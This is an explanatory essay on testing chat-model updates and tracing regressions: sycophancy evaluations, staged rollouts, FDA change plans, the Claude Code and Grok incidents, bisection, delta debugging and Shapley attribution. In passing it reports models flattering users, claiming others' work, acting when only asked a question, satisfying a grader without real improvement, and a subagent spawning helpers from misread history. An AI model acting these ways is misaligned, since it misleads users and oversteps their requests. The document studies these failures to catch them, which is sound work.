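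Past failures are another source of test prompts. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. A chat company could do the same with prompts that once produced flattery, and keep them in the test set long after the problem has gone.

Neither source covers a failure that nobody has thought of. To find such failures, the team can compare the old and new models' answers to the same real conversations and look for patterns in the differences. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 on its employees' coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged answers, and OpenAI grouped them by the user's situation and by what the model had done wrong. Some problems had become significantly more common, including treating existing work as the model's own and acting when the user had only asked a question.

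The monitor was worse at judging the severity of unfamiliar problems. OpenAI removed the description of each known problem from the monitor's instructions, then checked how the monitor rated examples of that problem. Of the cases it had previously rated 3 out of 4 for severity, it still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4, so people searching for new failures should also read some cases with lower ratings.

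It also helps to keep some measures out of training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This is reasonable, but a model may learn to satisfy a particular grader without improving as much in other ways. A separate set of conversations, judged by people or a different grader, would better test whether the improvement is real.

### When users and expert testers disagree

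Because users often rate flattering answers highly, favourable ratings should not outweigh an expert's concern about flattery. But an expert can be wrong, and if enough people try a new model, someone will usually dislike it.

The team can measure the concern by asking the testers to describe what bothers them, collecting prompts that should bring it out, and showing the testers unlabeled answers from the old and new models. If nine out of ten testers independently say that the new model flatters more, chance is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would produce this result only about 1% of the time. The team can then write a larger test and apply a margin to it.

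This might take a few days. If the concern is something that could harm users, launching before the results are in would be hard to justify, because the current release is still available and a short delay usually causes few problems.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported

After the April 2025 incident, OpenAI said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to run sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, offer an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and explain known limitations with each update.

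OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy in August 2025. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because it comes from a random sample of answers to real users.

OpenAI has reported sycophancy results less consistently since GPT-5. Its safety documents for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant don't include any, and neither do the safety and robustness results for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI may still run the evaluation internally, but outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy has increased again.

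OpenAI made more visible progress on emotional reliance. In May 2025, it was studying the issue but not testing for it before launch. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which became part of the standard safety review. The company has also disclosed regressions in several releases, as it promised.

There is less evidence that behaviour can block a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though offline tests showed a slight regression in emotional reliance and A/B tests showed a possible one. It released GPT-5.3 Instant despite lower scores on sexual content and self-harm. These decisions may have been reasonable, since a small regression need not cross a threshold, but OpenAI did not publish the thresholds. It did report that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. That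 test could block use of the model, but OpenAI presented it as protection against harmful actions by a model with dangerous hacking abilities, not as a check on personality.

Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before release. This resembles the promised alpha phase, but selected partners may use a model very differently from ordinary users who volunteer. The documents for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant do not report what hands-on testers thought of either model's personality, so it is unclear how much weight testers' opinions now carry.

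### Staged rollout and holdouts

In a staged rollout, a company might give the new model to 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, and wait several days at each stage. It should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion. It also needs to be able to switch back to the old model, because a new system prompt may not fix a problem that appears during the rollout. OpenAI has noted that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

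A rollout can reveal rare failures that an offline evaluation would miss. If a failure occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, a test with 20,000 prompts has an 18% chance of producing it at least once, while 300,000 real conversations have a 95% chance. Real users also bring long histories, stored memories and unusual requests that testers would not invent. OpenAI cautions that its small A/B tests give very imprecise estimates for rare mental-health failures, so it continues measuring after launch.

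Offline evaluations and online tests can give different results. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline tests about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers during online testing. The offline prompts may have been unrepresentative, or the online test may have been too small to detect the increase. A company should not be reassured by an online result like this unless it is precise enough to rule out an unacceptable increase in bad answers.

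Complaints about the April 2025 update began almost at once, so a slower rollout would probably have limited the number of people who received it, but only if OpenAI had acted on the complaints. If the company had instead relied on the user ratings that had favoured the model in the A/B test, it would have continued the rollout.

A holdout keeps a random group of users on an older version for months while everyone else receives several updates. With 500 million users, a 1% holdout contains five million people. If a harm normally affects one person in 10,000, it would affect about 500 people in the holdout. A 20% increase among the other users would be easy to detect if the company could identify the cases. In an A/B test with 50,000 people per group, the harm would affect only about five people in the old group, so the test could not detect the same increase.

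The comparison has to include people who stop using the product, or the results will leave out anyone an update has driven away. It also needs measures other than satisfaction and continued use, because if users enjoy flattery, both will be higher for the sycophantic model throughout the holdout. The company could grade a random sample of answers from each group for sycophancy, or ask users months later how a decision they had discussed with the model turned out.

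Even a good holdout produces results late. Some people may take six months to become dependent on a chatbot, and by then the company will have shipped several more updates to everyone else. The holdout can show that those updates together caused harm, but not which one was responsible. It also requires the company to keep an old model running and to withhold improvements from some users.

### What the FDA asks about several modifications

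The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But the FDA can approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

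In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that manufacturers include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Manufacturers should plan to test the entire device after each change and "in aggregate for the planned modifications". They should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The same two comparisons protect a chat model against slow decline.

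The plan also needs an impact assessment. The FDA asks the manufacturer to:

- compare the device with each change made individually to the device with no changes;
- discuss the benefits and risks of each change;
- explain how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective;
- discuss how making one change affects another;
- describe the cumulative impact of making all the changes.

The FDA wants this information to show that the combination is unlikely to create new, unaddressed risks. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. In the agency presentation *FDA Perspective*, Guerrieri (2025) cites that version as covering the "collective impact of modifications".

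Non-inferiority margins suit such a plan. Jha's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* gives the example of a manufacturer that retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The plan allows the update only if the monitor's ability to detect real emergencies stays within a margin set in advance.

US law also limits how far a device can drift through successive comparisons. Manufacturers bring many new devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. A chat company could similarly change its fixed reference only after a full review.

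The guidance is not binding and applies only to medical devices. Its impact assessment list doesn't set a limit on cumulative harm or require a particular experiment to measure interactions. The list may also be hard to apply to chat models, because a change to one can affect almost any answer. Guerrieri raises this problem for mental-health devices that use generative AI, asking how specific a planned change can be given the nature of the technology. Still, a company that had followed the FDA's list before the April 2025 update would have had to consider how its new reward signal affected the other changes.

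### Smaller releases or larger bundles

A company could avoid most of these difficulties by releasing one change at a time. If the model got worse, the company would first suspect the latest change, and could withdraw it without losing the others. This is a strong argument for smaller releases, but the order of release can determine which change is blamed. Suppose changes A and B are harmful only together. If the company ships A in May and B in June, the harm appears in June and the company blames B, even though removing A would also stop the harm.

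Small releases don't prevent accumulation either. If each release may add 1 point of sycophancy, five releases could add 5 points, whereas one bundle of the same five changes could add only 1. To prevent this, the company would have to divide the tolerance among the releases, which requires much larger tests, or rely on the comparison with a fixed reference.

Releasing the changes separately also requires more testing. OpenAI concluded from the April incident that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which implies that each release needs a full set of tests. Five separate releases would then need five rounds of hands-on testing and five staged rollouts. If each rollout took two weeks, the last change would reach everyone after ten weeks, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to shorten the tests.

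It makes sense for most companies to bundle some changes and release others separately. They can release memory features and system-prompt changes separately, since these are easy to switch off. They can bundle trained changes that affect different behaviours, such as a correction to date formats and a new set of chemistry problems. If two changes both affect the model's tone, the company should release them separately unless it has tested them together. When it releases them separately, it should still compare the second release with the version that had neither change.

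## Finding the responsible changes after a regression

Some regressions will get past even a careful release process, and the developer then has to work out which changes caused them. Anthropic had to do this in spring 2026, after users complained for weeks that its AI programming tool, Claude Code, was producing worse work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

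### Three changes to Claude Code

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks, and at high effort the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

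On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after a break. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of recent input, called a cache, to avoid processing the same text twice, but the copy expires when a session is idle. So the engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

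A bug made the program drop it again on every later turn. The model kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The bug also stopped later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner. Engineers fixed it on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. To shorten the output, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. Anthropic later concluded that the line had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and removed it on April 20.

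| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower effort setting affected people who kept the default, while the caching bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. The two overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three problems was present between April 10 and April 16. Different users therefore saw Claude Code get worse and recover at different times. Together, their reports looked like one vague decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. An average over all users can hide a serious fault. If a bug lowers the success rate from 80% to 60% in one session out of ten, the overall rate falls only to 78%.

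Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug hard to reproduce. One tested message queuing on Anthropic's servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm it.

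Meanwhile, users had records of the problems. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted towards editing straight away instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic found.

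Anthropic discovered the harm from the length limit through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the length limit, and Anthropic removed the line immediately. It did not publish the number of test prompts or the margin of error. When a team tests many lines on many evaluations, some will show a drop by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Since a prompt line is easy to remove, it was reasonable to act on this evidence.

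### Interaction, masking and ordinary faults

Anthropic had measured the loss of capability from the lower effort setting but underestimated how much users would mind it. The caching bug was an ordinary programming mistake. It involved several parts of the system and appeared only in resumed sessions, but a single change introduced it and a single fix removed it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the lower setting and the bug made each other worse during the 12 days when both were active.

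The length limit may have interacted with other prompt changes, as Anthropic's wording suggests, but the published evidence doesn't show that it did. The ablation measured the limit's effect only with all the other lines present. If adding the limit to the old prompt would have caused the same 3% drop, it was harmful by itself.

In the clearest interaction in the incident, the display change reduced the harm by suppressing the caching bug, an effect called masking. Suppose the bug spoils 20% of resumed sessions, the display change spoils none, and sessions with both work normally. The interaction is then 0 − 20 − 0 + 0 = −20 points. Masking helped the users who had both changes, but it misled the staff looking for the bug. It also means that removing a harmless change may expose a fault that another change introduced months earlier.

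Anthropic announced several changes to its process:

- More of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and ablations of individual lines will continue.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.
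- The company will improve its automated code reviewer and let it see more of the related code. In a later trial with that extra code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, though Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures fit the faults fairly well. However, using the public build alone would not have exposed the caching bug, because the display change hid it there too. Testers also need to use the product as customers do, which includes leaving a session idle and coming back to it.

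### Restoring service and reproducing the fault

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who run large computer systems, advises them to respond to a major failure by getting the system working as well as possible and preserving the evidence before they look for the cause. For a model update, restoring the system usually means going back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The team should first save the faulty weights, the system prompt, the settings, a list of active experiments and a sample of bad conversations.

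The next step is to check that the regression is real. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) examined 13,600 software test failures at Google. In about 40% of them, no code change was responsible because the test had failed by chance. A model team can check for this by rerunning the old and new versions on the same set of new prompts.

A regression sometimes has several small causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming tool, Codex, and found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web search feature by running evaluations with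 and without them.

To reproduce a fault, staff need the same setup as the users who reported it. OpenAI moved all its employees to the public version of Codex and removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. It also built tools to trace a reported conversation to the machine that processed it.

Some bugs appear only when a model does something specific and the surrounding software handles it badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects 255 of them. In one, a model assigned to a subtask read the history of the main task as instructions to itself and tried to start more helpers. The model may respond differently next time, so engineers may be unable to reproduce such a bug from the user's prompt alone. They should also replay the recorded model output through the software.

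### Separating the weights from everything else

Removing a trained change usually requires a new training run, so the team should find out early whether the regression comes from the weights or from something engineers can switch off. If the team saved both versions of the system, it can run the old weights with the new prompt, software and settings, and the new weights with the old prompt, software and settings.

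| Old weights, new prompt and software | New weights, old prompt and software | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | A change that engineers can switch off |
| Good | Bad | A trained change |
| Good | Good | A combination of both kinds |
| Bad | Bad | Separate faults of each kind |

Ablation can be quick when the cause is in the prompt. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced what its team called "horrific behavior" on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update had mistakenly restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and identified three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. Under these lines, Grok was not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct", was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and was to reply like a human and keep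 things engaging. xAI did not publish scores for each line alone, so we can't confirm whether the lines made each other worse, though it seems plausible.

Tracing a trained change takes longer, as OpenAI found with its models' tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI first compared groups of users and found that people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, mentions were about 78 times as common with that personality as without it.

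OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words. OpenAI applied this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit of using these words spread to answers without that prompt. A team that looks for a change's effects only where it applied the change may therefore rule that change out too soon.

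OpenAI could audit the rewards without retraining, but fixing the model required it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a line to the model's prompt in Codex as a stopgap. OpenAI couldn't measure how much of the habit the signal had caused without retraining the model both with and without the signal. The evidence is still much stronger than a match in timing, because OpenAI could see that the signal gave higher scores to the unwanted words.

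### Why bisection can blame the wrong change

When many changes could have caused the regression, developers often use bisection. They list the changes in the order they were made and test the version halfway between the last one known to be good and the first one known to be bad. They then repeat this in whichever half contains the switch from good to bad. Ten tests are enough for about 1,000 changes.

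Suppose a team made eight changes in order, and the product fails only when it contains both the third and the sixth. Bisection first tests the version with changes 1 to 4, which passes, then 1 to 6, which fails, then 1 to 5, which passes. It therefore identifies change 6 as the cause, just as a company that releases one change at a time tends to blame the latest. Removing change 3 would also fix the failure, and change 3 might be less valuable than change 6.

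Accumulation causes a similar mistake. If several changes each make a model slightly more sycophantic, bisection identifies only the one that pushed the total past the limit as the cause. Masking can mislead the search even more. Suppose change 2 introduces a bug, change 4 hides it and change 7 removes whatever was hiding it. Bisection then identifies change 7 as the cause, even though change 7 may contain no mistake.

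Changes that all went into one training run have no natural order. A team can put them in any order and build the intermediate versions, but if two changes together cause the regression, the order determines which one the search finds.

### How delta debugging finds both changes

Delta debugging avoids this problem by testing combinations that never existed in the product's history. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, describes the method as follows:

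1. Split the changes into two halves, add each half to the old version and test it.
2. If one half fails, split that half and continue the search there.
3. If both halves pass, the failure needs changes from each of them, which Zeller calls interference. Search each half in turn while keeping the whole of the other half in place.
4. Stop when each search has narrowed to a single change.

The table applies this to the eight changes.

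| Test | Changes included | Result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass | Each half contains part of the cause |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5 to 8 | Fail | The cause in the first half is 3, 4 or both |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Fail | Change 3 is responsible |
| 6 | 1 to 4 and 5, 6 | Fail | The cause in the second half is 5, 6 or both |
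| 7 | 1 to 4 and 5 | Pass | |
| 8 | 1 to 4 and 6 | Fail | Change 6 is responsible |

Zeller uses the same example but stops at the seventh test. Zeller's algorithm, as defined, also requires the eighth, because changes 5 and 6 might both have been necessary. The team should then add only changes 3 and 6 to the old version. If that version fails, and the full set passes when either one is removed, the team has good evidence that the two are jointly responsible. Testing every combination of the eight changes would require 256 versions.

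The number of tests needed to find the changes responsible for a regression depends on how many there are. Zeller needs five tests to find a single responsible change among eight, and 14 when the failure requires all eight.

Zeller developed delta debugging after a new release of GDB, a tool for finding faults in programs, stopped working with a graphical interface called DDD. The two GDB releases differed by 178,000 lines, which Zeller's software grouped into 8,721 changes. Rebuilding GDB took about six minutes on average, so testing each change separately would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging found the responsible change in 470 tests, which took 48 hours.

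Most of the early tests gave no result because the mixed code would not build. When this happens, the extended algorithm splits the changes into smaller groups, so that each test version is closer to one known to work. When Zeller also grouped the changes by directory, file and the names they used, the search took 289 tests and 20 hours. It found that a programmer had changed "Arguments" to "Argument list" in a message, which DDD could then no longer read.

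Zeller's guarantee of finding a minimal set of responsible changes depends on three assumptions:

- **Adding more changes never cures a failure.** Masking breaks this rule. The search will still find something that contributes to the failure, but it may include changes that are not needed.
- **The failure has only one cause.** If either of two changes is enough to cause it, the search finds one of them. The team has to remove that change and search again.
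- **Every combination gives a clear result.** A mixture of code changes may not build, and a gated reward signal has no meaning without the signal that controls the gate.

The search can mislead when a regression comes from the accumulated harm of several changes. Suppose eight changes do equal harm and a model fails once it contains any six of them. The steps above return changes 1, 2, 5 and 6, even though a model with only those four would pass the test and the other four did just as much harm. A team that suspects accumulation should measure the size of each change's effect instead of searching with a pass-or-fail test.

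Delta debugging suits prompts well because testing them requires no training. *DDOR* (2026) uses it to cut a prompt that a model needlessly refuses down to the fragment that triggers the refusal. A team could also use it to shorten a long conversation that produces flattery, or to search a long system prompt for groups of harmful lines. With trained changes, each of the eight tests in the table could require a new training run, and the team has to wait for most results before choosing the next test. Training several combinations at once, as in the designs for testing before launch, may then be faster.

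### Searching when the tests are unreliable

A language model that flatters too often will still give many good answers, so the answer to one prompt is weak evidence of whether a version is faulty. jankara's *Git stochastic bisection* warns that one false result can send a bisection into an unrelated part of the history. Delta debugging has the same weakness. If each of the eight tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about a third.

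The simplest remedy is to repeat each test. Henderson and colleagues assume that a good version sometimes fails by chance but a broken version never passes. If a good version fails with probability f, the number of runs needed to reach confidence C is

log(1 − C) / log(f), rounded up

If a good version fails 20% of its test runs, the chance that it fails six in a row is less than 1 in 10,000. But the assumption that a bad version always fails doesn't fit most model behaviour, since a model that flatters in 30% of its answers passes 70% of single-prompt tests for flattery.

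A model team can instead set a cut-off between the known rates. Suppose the old version flatters in 5% of answers and the faulty one in 30%. If the team gives each version it tests 50 prompts and counts it as faulty when at least eight answers are flattering, it will misjudge good and faulty versions each less than 1% of the time. Smaller regressions take far more prompts to detect. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from 77% with similar reliability would take about 4,000 independent prompts per version. The effects of trained changes also vary between training runs, which these prompt counts don't account for.

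Bayesian methods use test results more efficiently. The algorithm in Henderson and colleagues' study assigns a probability to each change being the culprit and to there being no culprit. It updates these probabilities after every test, then picks the next version to test near the point that divides the total probability in half. When there was a real culprit, the algorithm identified it about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for ordinary bisection. Its advantage was much larger when the original failure had happened by chance.

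hauntsaninja (2026), in *Git Bayesect*, extends this approach to cases where both good and bad versions sometimes fail, such as an evaluation whose pass rate has dropped from 95% to 75%. Suppose eight ordered changes are equally suspect, and the version with the first four fails 6 of 30 prompts. That result is about 54 times as likely at a 75% pass rate as at 95%. The probability that the culprit is among the first four changes therefore rises from 50% to about 98%. The tool can also estimate the two pass rates during the search, so the developer doesn't need to know them in advance.

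A search also needs fewer tests if it starts with the changes most likely to be responsible. Henderson and colleagues give more initial probability to changes in files closely connected to the failing test. *BISCEPTER* (2026) reports that, in three large software systems, half the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes. Favouring recent changes cut the number of search steps by about 26% on average. A team searching a bundle could start with the pairs of changes it had listed as risky before launch.

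These methods still search an ordered history for a single point where the regression begins. They can overcome noise, but if two changes are jointly responsible, they will identify only the later one, with high confidence. Ocariza, a researcher at SAP, found that bisection can work very well for finding changes that slow software down, but is sensitive to the choice of baseline and to how much results vary at each version.

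### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

Once a team has measured the combinations, managers may want to know how much of the regression each change caused. When changes interact, someone has to decide how to divide the interaction's effect among them. The usual method is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the effect of adding each change over every possible order of adding the changes one at a time.

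If v(S) is the model's score with a set of changes S, and there are n changes in total, the share of change i is the sum, over every set S that does not contain i, of

[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of changes in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those changes come before i.

In the earlier invented example, a model scores 70 with neither change, 72 with A, 71.5 with B and 68 with both. With only two changes, each change's share equals its main effect, which is −0.75 for A and −1.25 for B. The shares add up to the total loss of 2 points, and each includes half of the −5.5 interaction.

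*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to explain why one group of training settings works better than another. It starts from a reference configuration and tests every subset of the settings that differ, which is very similar to comparing a bundle with the previous release. In the paper's experiments, some interactions involved many settings, but single settings and small groups explained most of the improvement. If this also holds for a bundle, a team could learn most of what it needs from single changes and pairs. Tuning settings is a different task from combining new data and rewards, though, so it may not.

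Supporters of Shapley values point out that no other method satisfies four reasonable conditions, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves. The changes' shares must add up to the total effect, a change that never makes a difference must get nothing, and changes that play the same role must get equal shares. If the outcome is the sum of two measures, each change's share must be the sum of its shares for those measures.

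These conditions determine the arithmetic, but the team still has to choose what to compare. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different answers, which they say makes the uniqueness result meaningless. For a model update, the blame assigned to each change can depend on whether the team compares the bundle with the previous release or with the model before post-training.

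Dividing responsibility equally among changes is also a choice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that when an effect appears only if every factor is present, each factor gets an equal share of it. Suppose change A is a carelessly built reward signal and change B is a sound memory feature that exposes the flaw in A. If the harm requires both, they get equal shares, although most engineers would consider A the one to repair.

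If A shipped in May and B in June, averaging over both orders includes one that never happened. Following the actual order gives A a gain of 2 points and B a loss of 4. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) argues that averaging over causally impossible orders measures something different from a contribution that follows the order of causes. The case for averaging is stronger when the changes could have shipped in either order, since B's team shouldn't take all the blame just because it finished later.

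Shapley values can also hide the information a team needs to fix a regression. The table uses the earlier example of a bundle that raises sycophancy from 5% to 30%, either because A and B cause the increase only together or because each is enough to cause it alone.

| Measure | Harm needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Increase from adding one to the old release | 0 points | 25 points |
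| Decrease from removing one from the bundle | 25 points | 0 points |
| Shapley share of each | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

The shares are identical, but removing one change solves the problem only in the first case, so a team should report the individual scores as well as the shares. Shapley values reveal overlap between two components better than ablation does. *ModelLens* (2026) reports such an overlap in a system that recommends AI models, where a model's name and its description were each useful alone but added less together.

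Exact Shapley values require many runs because every combination of changes has to be tested. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) calculates them for eight groups of arithmetic training examples from measurements of every combination. Some pairwise interactions changed sign during training, so a team that uses shorter training runs to save money could blame the wrong pair. In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma and Li (2022) avoid rerunning a large advertising system by predicting how its results would have differed if one input had not changed. Shapley values calculated this way are only as accurate as the predictions, which would be hard to make for a training change that no one had tested alone.

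A team can't tell from the shares which changes to keep. In the invented example with a total loss of 2 points, both A and B have negative shares, so a team that removed every change with a negative share would return to the old release, which scored 70. Removing only B would leave the best version, which scores 72.
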